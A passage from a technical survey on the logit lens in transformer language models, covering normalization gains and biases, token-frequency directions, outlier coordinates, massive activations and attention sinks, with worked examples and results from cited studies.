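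Xu then tested which directions of the final state matter for the prediction. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in $W$ and replaced the state's component there with its average. These replacements moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average.

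This happens because these directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". The prediction changed more than under random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. This suggests that, in a lens readout, a small error in a middle-layer state could swap the top two tokens while barely changing most other logits.

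Folding preserves a model's outputs but can change measurements of its weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) examines the Composition Score, which estimates from weights alone how strongly one attention head feeds another. In GPT-2 Small, the score changed substantially after the usual weight preprocessing, which includes folding. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different scores if they load it with different settings.

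### The stored gains of Gemma 2

Gemma models store a vector $w$ and use $\gamma = 1 + w$ as the gain. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, exported the final normalization of Gemma-2-27B and found stored values from about −1.10 to 81.50. The gains therefore run from about −0.10 to 82.50. At least one is negative, so it reverses the sign of its coordinate.

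If a program doesn't add 1 to the stored values, its error is about 1% at the largest gain. At the smallest gain, it uses −1.10 instead of −0.10, which is eleven times too large in magnitude. A coordinate with a stored value of zero is multiplied by 0 instead of 1, which removes it. The resulting tokens may still look plausible if the large gains dominate.

Hollowell also warns against guessing the convention from the stored weights. An average near zero usually indicates the $1+w$ form, but the weights of this final normalization are too large for that test to work, so one has to check the model's code. Comparing the lens's output with the model's at the last layer also shows whether the wrong convention was used.

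The range of gains does not show how unevenly the model treats its coordinates because, by the rescaling argument, the column of $W_U$ that a gain of 82 multiplies could have small entries. The average length of the residual stream drops from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43, and this drop must come from what the layers add to the stream. Hollowell attributes the drop to the final normalization, but that normalization acts only after the last of the 46 layers.

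### Projecting weight and steering vectors

Researchers also pass vectors that are not hidden states through the unembedding. Examples are the output weights of an MLP neuron and steering vectors, which people add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Suppose that someone adds $v$ to the final state $h$ and holds the scale fixed. For RMSNorm the logits change by

$$\Delta z = \frac{W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,v}{s(h)}.$$

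For LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean of $v$. The bias cancels because it is the same before and after the change, and the scale does not affect the order of the tokens. The tokens that $v$ directly raises the most are therefore those that score highest under the effective output matrix, without the bias.

Multiplying by $W_U$ alone gives the same list if the matrix already contains the gain or if all gains are equal and positive. It is also correct for vectors that lie after the gain, such as $\beta$ or the difference between two fully normalized states. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, $W_U$ alone also validly measures how closely a vector resembles each token's input embedding, but this is different from the vector's effect on the output logits.

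Hollowell compared the two projections on Gemma-2-27B, using 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each about one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged Gemma's layer 31 states over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Multiplying many of these vectors by the raw $W_U$ gave fitting words, such as "panic" and "paranoia" for afraid and "guilt" for guilty, mixed with unrelated fragments.

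Applying the final RMSNorm first made most lists worse. "Guilt" dropped out of the top five for guilty, and fragments ranked first for afraid and surprised. The list for angry stayed clean, and the one for calm arguably improved. RMSNorm's division cannot reorder tokens, and Gemma's version has no bias, so the gain alone must have caused these changes.

Hollowell concludes that the raw projection is the right tool for such vectors, arguing that a real hidden state has a baseline that limits the effect of the large gains, while a difference of averages has none. However, the formula for $\Delta z$ multiplies $v$ by the gains whatever the baseline is, and the baseline affects only the scale, which is the same for all tokens. A mismatch between layers seems a more likely cause. The model learned its gains for final states, and the coordinates with large gains may contain something else at layer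 31.

The raw projection's list may also be more readable partly because some of its words reflect the input rather than the output. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output, and Hollowell found that averages of the stories' input embeddings reproduce much of the arrangement of the emotion vectors at layer 31 (a similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical). A more readable list does not show that the vector makes those tokens more likely. Testing that requires adding the vector to the residual stream and measuring the change in the output.

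### When LayerNorm can be left out

Belrose and colleagues interpreted weight matrices by multiplying vectors from them by the unembedding $W_U$ and listing the top tokens. In a footnote, they justify leaving out softmax and LayerNorm on the grounds that both preserve rank order, provided that the vector has zero mean or the unembedding is centred over its coordinates.

The argument is correct for softmax and for the division by the scale, and the proviso covers the subtraction of the mean. But LayerNorm also has a gain and a bias, which the footnote does not mention. In the example, leaving out the gain changes the winner from B to A. The footnote's claim therefore holds only if $W_U$ already includes the gain and any centring over coordinates was done after the gain was folded in. Leaving out the bias can also change the order, but it is right to do so here, because a weight vector is added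 to a state and the bias is the same whether or not the vector is added.

Belrose and colleagues built the first version of many of these experiments using TransformerLens, so its default folding may have met the condition. The choice could matter for their results because the margins were small. They scored each token list by the average similarity of its tokens in a separate word-embedding model. With the logit lens, the rows of the MLP output matrices of a small Pythia model scored 0.080, compared with 0.069 for randomly shuffled matrices.

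### The bias and token frequency

The term $W_U\beta$ depends on neither the hidden state nor the layer, so it adds the same score $w_v \cdot \beta$ to token $v$ in every readout. The model also adds these scores to its own output, so they are not an error of the lens. But they affect the ranking more when the scores from the hidden state differ less between tokens.

Adding $\beta = (1,0,0,0)$ to the example raises A's logit by 1 to 1.82, which puts it above B's at 1.63. If the fourth coordinate of the state is 100 instead of 0, the state contributes only 0.02 to A's logit and 0.04 to B's. The bias then determines the outcome almost alone, and A gets 73% of the probability that the two tokens share. The commas and common words that Katz and colleagues read out of near-zero gradients were an extreme case, in which only the bias was left.

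Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, measured what the bias favours. They ran BERT and GPT-2 on 5,000 text sequences with and without $\beta$ and averaged the predicted probabilities over all positions. They then computed the KL divergence between this average and the word frequencies of the training text:

| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
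|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Without the bias, the models gave rare words too much probability and common words too little. In GPT-2 Small, the score $w_v\cdot\beta$ had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers, its correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Removing BERT's separate output bias, which has one number per token and could store word frequencies directly, had much less effect than removing $\beta$.

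The table compares averages, whereas perplexity measures how much individual predictions worsen. Removing the bias raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 Small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. The bias is therefore a likely source of common words in weak readouts from the smaller models, but a less likely one in the larger models.

Kobayashi and colleagues also report that states in BERT-base are almost perpendicular to the bias before the model adds it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. They take this as evidence that the states do not contain the frequency information. But random vectors with 768 coordinates would average about 0.03, so some alignment remains. They left the gain for future work.

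Yamagiwa and colleagues separate the same two parts in GPT-2 Small. They write each logit as a part that depends on the input, scaled by the gain, plus the fixed term $w_v\cdot\beta$, which they treat as a statistic of the token related to how likely the model is to generate it. (A test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, which a later section describes, also measured the bias.)

Whether a readout should include the bias depends on its purpose. Including the bias shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, while leaving it out isolates the state's own contribution to the logits. Differences in logits between two layers are the same either way, because the bias cancels.

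### Token frequency in models without a bias

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm without a bias, yet they too have to predict common tokens more often than rare ones. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that one direction of the unembedding encodes token frequency in all three families and in Pythia. They looked for a vector $d_{\text{prior}}$ for which $\text{softmax}(W_U d_{\text{prior}})$ reproduces the token frequencies of a large text collection. A least-squares fit to the log frequencies gives this vector without running the model.

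With so many coordinates, a good fit could be an artefact, so Liu and colleagues also ran the fit on untrained weights. The result was about as far from the true frequencies as a uniform distribution. In Pythia, the remaining error fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps.

They then split the fully normalized final state $y$ into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it:

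$$y = \lambda\,d_{\text{prior}} + y_{\text{context}}, \qquad p_v \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v)^{\lambda}\; e^{\,w_v \cdot y_{\text{context}}},$$

where $p_{\text{prior}}$ is the distribution that $d_{\text{prior}}$ encodes. At $\lambda = 1$ token frequency has its full weight, at 0 it has none, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes common tokens down.

In GPT-2 the bias contributes a fixed amount to this component. In models without a bias, the hidden state has to supply all of it, and the amount varies with the context. Liu and colleagues found that, for prompts ending in "we can find the", $\lambda$ was higher when the prompt began with "In this world" than with "In the Louvre". Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens and jumped back up where they spliced in a different article, so it depends on the information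 in the context rather than the context's length. In Llama-3.1-70B it became negative. Reducing $\lambda$ improved a small Llama model's results on school maths problems, while increasing it made them worse.

A common word at the top of a Llama readout can therefore come from the state's component along $d_{\text{prior}}$, but not from the normalization bias. Liu and colleagues measured $\lambda$ on final states, but the same projection works on any lens readout and would show how much of the readout reflects token frequency alone.

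### The ellipse of possible logits

The gain and bias also limit which logits a lens can produce. Normalized states lie on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the gain. The unembedding maps this ellipsoid into the much larger logit space, so the logits also lie on an ellipsoid, centred at $W_U\beta$. For LayerNorm, this ellipsoid has one fewer dimension because the coordinates of $\hat h$ average zero. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the divisor keeps the states slightly inside the surface, but this hardly matters in large models.

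No state can therefore give token $v$ a logit above

$$\sqrt d\,\|\gamma \odot w_v\| + w_v\cdot\beta.$$

In the example without a bias, A's logit can never exceed 1, while B's can reach 4.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the ellipsoid, which it calls an ellipse, to identify which model produced an output. The test maps the output back through the unembedding, subtracts the bias, divides by the gain and checks whether the resulting vector has the right length. Among outputs from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, the true source always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from a late training checkpoint of the same model.

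Someone without the weights could in theory reconstruct the ellipse from many outputs. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, this takes about 8.4 million outputs, and the computing time grows as $d^6$. The reconstruction recovers only properties of the product $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, not the two factors separately, as the rescaling argument implies.

The ellipse can be used to test logit-lens software at every layer, whereas comparing the readout with the model's output works only at the last layer. A readout that omits the gain or applies it twice will generally not lie on the ellipse. But the test gives no information about the input state, because a correct program would put even a random vector's readout on the ellipse.

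## Rogue dimensions and massive activations: what they are and how they arise

Outlier coordinates can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the other coordinates of a hidden state. The term "outlier" covers three phenomena that occur at different tokens and in different layers.

### Three kinds of outlier

A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across tokens is so large that it dominates similarity measures. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) finds rogue dimensions by calculating how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine similarity of random token pairs, then ranking the coordinates without setting a threshold.

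A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate and one token position. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer.

A last-layer outlier is a coordinate with extreme values for most inputs, usually in the last layer only. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) rank the absolute values of all of a layer's coordinates over 50,000 text samples and select each coordinate whose median value falls in the top 1%. In eight models with 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, they find between 4 and 38 last-layer outliers per model. They multiply the last-layer states directly by the unembedding, so these states have apparently already passed through the final normalization. They name large gains and biases in that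 normalization as one cause of the outliers, so some of the outliers may be much less extreme in the residual stream itself.

| Phenomenon | Tokens | Layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimension | Tokens in general | Strongest in later layers | Coordinate 667 of XLNet |
| Massive activation | The first token and sometimes a few others | All but the first and last few | Coordinates 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B |
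| Last-layer outlier | At least half of all tokens | Mostly the last | 36 coordinates of Pythia-12B |

A variance-based test for rogue dimensions can pick up massive activations instead. GPT-2's second-to-last layer contains values of up to 3,000. Suppose one token in a sequence of 128 has the value 3,000 at some coordinate, while the other tokens have values near zero. That single token raises the coordinate's standard deviation to about 264, so the test would identify a rogue dimension. Consistent with this, Timkey and van Schijndel found that their highest-variance coordinates often had distinctive values at the first position or at full stops.

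In other models the phenomena occur in different coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B for "outlier features", an older term for coordinates with magnitudes above 6 at many tokens and in many layers. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

### The share of one coordinate in cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two states $u$ and $v$ is a sum with one term per coordinate:

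$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four language models in their study have 768 coordinates, so with equal contributions each coordinate would supply 0.13% of the total. The table shows the three largest shares, with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, for comparison:

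| Model | Average similarity | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. That mean alone contributes 32,400 to a hidden state's squared length, compared with about 460 from the other 767 coordinates together.

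A coordinate with a large mean and the same value for every token raises all similarities but keeps their order, whereas one with a large variance also determines which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and calculated how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. They explained only 2.8% in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three were removed. Cosine similarity in these layers therefore measures mainly one to three coordinates. After five were removed, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

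### Removing coordinates from one layer or from all

A coordinate that dominates similarity may have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and the changed predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. This mismatch was less pronounced in BERT.

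They removed a coordinate by setting its normalization gain and bias to zero. For GPT-2's last layer, these must be the parameters of the final normalization, which are applied after the division by the scale. The test therefore shows that these coordinates contribute little to the logits through the unembedding. It does not measure their effect on the scale, which affects every other coordinate.

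Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They searched the weights instead of the hidden states. In BERT, a post-norm model, each layer ends with a LayerNorm, and they selected coordinates whose gain and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. (They relaxed this rule for BERT-large and RoBERTa.) BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all layers raised the loss sharply, whereas doing the same to random coordinates had almost no effect:

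| Model | Original loss | Outliers set to zero | Random coordinates set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

Removing both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered BERT-base's scores on language-understanding tasks by 9 to 44 points. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered the scores by at most 3 points, so the model can largely learn to do without them.

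The number of layers from which outliers are removed explains much of the disagreement. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing them from BERT's last layer alone did little harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Removing outliers from the last layer affects only the output step, but removing them from all layers also changes the input to every later attention and MLP computation.

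The two studies may also have removed different coordinates. For XLNet, Kovaleva and colleagues chose the coordinates whose removal did the most damage, which don't necessarily include the one that dominates cosine similarity. Removing two of them raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. GPT-2 was more robust to removing one coordinate, which raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six raised its perplexity more than 300-fold.

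In some newer models, the last layer's outliers matter too. When Macocco and colleagues set all of them to zero at once, next-token accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It fell by less than half a point in OPT-13B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, much as Timkey and van Schijndel's results for GPT-2 would suggest. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

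When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 samples. They conclude that these dimensions usually promote common words. Earlier research on BERT found the reverse, that the model predicts common words more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the rule for selecting outliers may explain the disagreement.

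### Massive activations in LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B short sentences and found at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values in a middle layer. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. All were at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations at coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

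The values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% |
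| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. The exact size of a massive activation therefore carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers depend on its presence. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare it to a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

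Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 models. They placed the special beginning-of-sequence token before each text, as most models expect, whereas the earlier study had left it out by default. Setting the values to their averages was again almost harmless. The effect of setting them to zero depended on the model, as these perplexities on WikiText show:

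| Model | Original | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

OLMo 2 had no massive activations, so the collapse of LLaMA2 is not typical of all language models. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on these values. The damage tended to be greater where the values rise and fall abruptly, but Gemma-7B was an exception.

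### From the first spike to its cancellation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations form and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP of layer 2 writes extreme values into the residual stream. Later layers change those coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the values stay almost constant. The MLP of layer 31 then writes values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to their normal range. In Qwen3-8B, the extreme values first appear at layer 7, and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them. The model's final normalization therefore receives a state without these values, but a logit lens applied to a middle layer normalizes a state that still contains them.

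The MLPs in these models compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $x$ is the normalized state. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero. If SiLU changed nothing, every output coordinate would be a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which makes it quadratic in $x$. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single direction $s$ dominates this quadratic function at the coordinates with massive activations:

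$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2.$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ is exceptionally large for only a few coordinates $k$. Only states that point along $s$ receive extreme values at these coordinates. Because $s$ is nearly the same for all these coordinates, the extreme values appear together and in fixed proportions.

The first token almost always points along $s$ when it reaches this MLP. It can attend only to itself, so a layer's attention applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and this map turns it toward $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token of the vocabulary in the first position, 98.4 to 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, depending on the model. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions. Full stops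 and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they undergo a similar transformation.

The gated MLP makes large spikes easier to produce, but it is not essential. In 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the largest value was 3,818 with the gated MLP and 3,369 with an older, ungated design. It was still 688 with a single linear layer in place of the MLP and 637 with attention layers only. In those last two variants, the values built up gradually over several layers.

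### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The weights of an attention head always sum to 1, so the head must attend to something. It can put the excess weight on a token with a nearly constant state.

The normalization at the start of each layer makes the states of tokens with massive activations nearly identical. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives a state with 4,096 coordinates a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by it leaves about 55 and −32 at those two coordinates, while a median value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. These tokens therefore have nearly identical keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts, so a head can learn queries that match them in any text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that all other tokens receive nearly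 the same contribution from these attention sinks, so the sinks add a constant to the attention output.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that they do, and that models learn them because ordinary attention has no built-in bias. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues report that this remedy fails in some other cases.

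*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* links the two phenomena in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. But the trained models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that sinks can form without massive activations. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are:

| Variant of a 7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
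| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Pre-norm, trained without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Output of each sublayer also normalized | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Tanh-based function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Without weight decay, massive activations were three times as large, but attention sinks became less common. The variant with the smallest massive activations had the most sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, and the one that tends to arise in pre-norm models, but sinks can form without them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations cause sinks, and proposes that both limit how much attention mixes information between tokens.

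Normalizing each sublayer's output, as in the third row, does not always keep spikes small. It may explain why OLMo 2 has none, but Gemma models use the same arrangement and still have massive activations. In Gemma 3, some values exceed 65,536, more than a common 16-bit number format can store. Owen and colleagues trace them to the output normalization itself, which can produce large values because it multiplies by a gain, which can be large, after the division.

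### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked for the trigger in the input to the MLP that writes the spike. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the normalized states entering the second layer's MLP. In one example, the first token's coordinate 894 was 8.8, and its other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. At the later tokens, coordinate 894 was close to 1 or smaller.

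To test whether this coordinate was enough, they fed the MLP random vectors with a few large entries. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. The difference comes from the weights. As the value $x$ at coordinate 894 grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. One column of $W_{\text{down}}$ supplies almost all of that vector, and the column is concentrated on the coordinates that develop massive activations. Five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also have such a gating coordinate, but its position differs, and in three of them its value has to be strongly negative to produce massive activations.

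Mao and colleagues then changed coordinate 894 of the first token in ten ordinary sentences. The first token originally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or lower eliminated the massive activations and reduced this share to about 46%, but at any value from −2.5 upward, including zero, the share stayed near 89%. A large value is enough to produce a spike from a random vector, but in a real first token the sink survives without one. Other coordinates must contribute, so "controls" is too strong a word for coordinate 894. The remaining 46% doesn't show how much of the sink is independent of the spike, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first.

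Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption that SiLU changes almost nothing. They found that, for first tokens, its input and output had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The quadratic growth does not depend on this assumption, since for a large input SiLU removes the negative terms and passes the positive ones. The formula with a single direction $s$ may still describe models other than LLaMA-2-7B poorly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* likewise locates the origin in one layer, but attributes it to the normalization's parameters as well as the MLP's.

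### Layers that write to coordinates they barely read

These accounts explain how a spike starts but not why the next layers leave it in place. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, propose that later layers give little weight to the coordinates with massive activations when they read the residual stream, yet continue to write to them. For a weight matrix that reads the stream, let $a_k$ be the column that multiplies coordinate $k$. Their erasure score is

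$$\mathrm{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + \|a_k\|^2 / \overline{\|a\|^2}},$$

where the bar denotes the average over all columns. The score is 0.5 for a coordinate with average weight and approaches 1 for one that the matrix ignores. For matrices that write, they use rows instead of columns. The table gives the median scores for their Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters. The last column follows from the score:

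| Matrix | Score | Squared weight relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values (reads) | 0.75 | 33% |
| Attention queries (reads) | 0.65 | 54% |
| Attention keys (reads) | 0.55 | 82% |
| MLP input (reads) | 0.63 | 59% |
| Attention output (writes) | 0.51 | 96% |
| MLP output (writes) | 0.49 | 104% |

Almost all coordinates with massive activations scored higher than the others on the value, query and MLP input matrices. But their term for this, "read-blindness", overstates the effect. The scores come from whichever layer ignores a coordinate most, and even there the value matrix keeps a third of the average squared weight. A normalized value of 55 would still have a large influence at that weight. The keys show the weakest effect on this measure, which fits the role of massive activations in attention sinks, since a sink's key has to be distinctive. (A second measure, based on directions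 that a matrix nearly ignores, shows a clearer effect for the keys.)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained versions of the model in which one set of matrices had to read all coordinates equally. Constraining the value matrix this way reduced the largest activation only from 2,270 to about 2,100, and the other matrices still gave the massive coordinates little weight. Constraining the MLP input reduced the largest activation to 681, but this version froze those weights at random values, so the MLP's reduced ability to learn may be responsible. No single matrix is therefore necessary for massive activations. During ordinary training, the MLP's low reading weights became distinctive after 2,300 steps and its strong amplification after 4,500, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that this order does not prove that one causes the other.

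Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also contradict the finding of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the affected coordinates share one trigger direction. In the model Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied, the directions for different massive coordinates had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, only slightly higher than the 0.46 for ordinary coordinates. However, the two measurements are not equivalent, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues averaged over all layers, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined the layers that write or cancel the spike.

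Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also select coordinates differently. Their stated threshold is only five times the median, and a coordinate qualifies if it reaches that value at any token in any layer. If values were normally distributed, nearly every coordinate would pass this test in a large enough sample. They report only 5 to 10 coordinates per model, so they may have used a stricter threshold in practice.

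Low reading weights also cannot explain how the spike ends. The layer that cancels it must write large values only at the affected tokens, so its input must distinguish those tokens from the rest. After normalization, their states consist almost entirely of the massive coordinates. The cancelling layer must therefore respond strongly to the coordinates that the layers before it supposedly ignore.

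## How outlier coordinates change the tokens a lens reports

An outlier coordinate affects a lens readout both by raising the scale by which the final normalization divides every coordinate and by adding to the logits through its own column of the effective output matrix. Separating the outlier from the rest of the state shows how large each effect can get.

### Splitting the logits

Let $h_O$ contain the outlier coordinates of a hidden state $h$, with zeros elsewhere, and let $h_R$ contain all the others, so that $h = h_O + h_R$. As before, $u_v$ is token $v$'s row of the effective output matrix. Then

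$$z_v = \frac{u_v\cdot h_R}{s(h)} + \frac{u_v\cdot h_O}{s(h)} + w_v\cdot\beta,$$

where the last term exists only in models with a normalization bias. Both parts of the state have the same divisor, the scale of the complete state. Let $r = \|h_O\|/\|h\|$ be the outliers' share of the state's length, and let $z^R_v$ be the logit that the rest would give on its own, without the bias. For an RMS scale,

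$$z_v = \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z^R_v + \frac{u_v\cdot h_O}{s(h)} + w_v\cdot\beta.$$

(For LayerNorm, one first centres the rows $u_v$ over their coordinates, and the square root is then only approximate.)

The square root shrinks the logits from the rest. At $r = 0.99$ they keep 14% of their size, equivalent to a softmax temperature of about 7. The scaling doesn't change how these logits rank the tokens.

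The middle term adds the outlier's token scores, which can change how the tokens rank. If one coordinate $k$ grows without limit, its normalized value approaches $\pm\sqrt d$, so its scores approach $\pm\sqrt d\,u_{v,k}$. Once an outlier dominates the state, further growth hardly changes its scores but continues to shrink the other coordinates' contributions.

The bias scores keep their full size. If the gains at the outlier coordinates are close to zero, the bias scores are almost all that remains as $r$ approaches 1, and the top tokens become the common words to which the bias gives high scores. In a model without a bias, the probabilities become nearly uniform.

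At the average sizes that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations raise the scale to about 46. If the other values follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.2, the scale would be about 0.3 without the massive activations. The other values' contribution to the logits therefore shrinks about 150-fold, which reduces a lead of 10 logits to 0.06. The larger massive activation has a normalized value of 55, so it separates two tokens by 2.8 logits if their entries in its column of the effective output matrix differ by 0.05.

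Those scores would also be nearly the same in any text, because normalization makes the states of tokens with massive activations almost identical. A lens should therefore list almost the same tokens for the first word of a text as for a later full stop.

### An outlier that the gain hides

In the running example, the state is $(2,1,1,100)$ and the gain is $(0.5, 2, 1, 0.01)$. Token A reads the first coordinate and B the second. Now add a token C that reads the fourth, where the outlier is. The scale is 50, and the last row uses the bias $(1,0,0,0)$ from before:

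| Readout | Logits of A, B and C | Top token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain left out | 0.04, 0.02, 2.00 | C | 78% |
| Gain applied | 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 | B | 34% |
| Gain and bias applied | 1.02, 0.04, 0.02 | A | 57% |

The same state gives three different winners. Without the gain, C wins with a score of 2.0, the most that any coordinate can contribute when $d = 4$. The gain of 0.01 reduces this score to 0.02, and B wins. B would also win without the outlier, but with a probability of 61%. The gain therefore removes the outlier's effect on which token wins but not its effect on the confidence, because the division by the scale happens before the gain is applied. The result is also fragile, because C would win again at any gain above 0.02.

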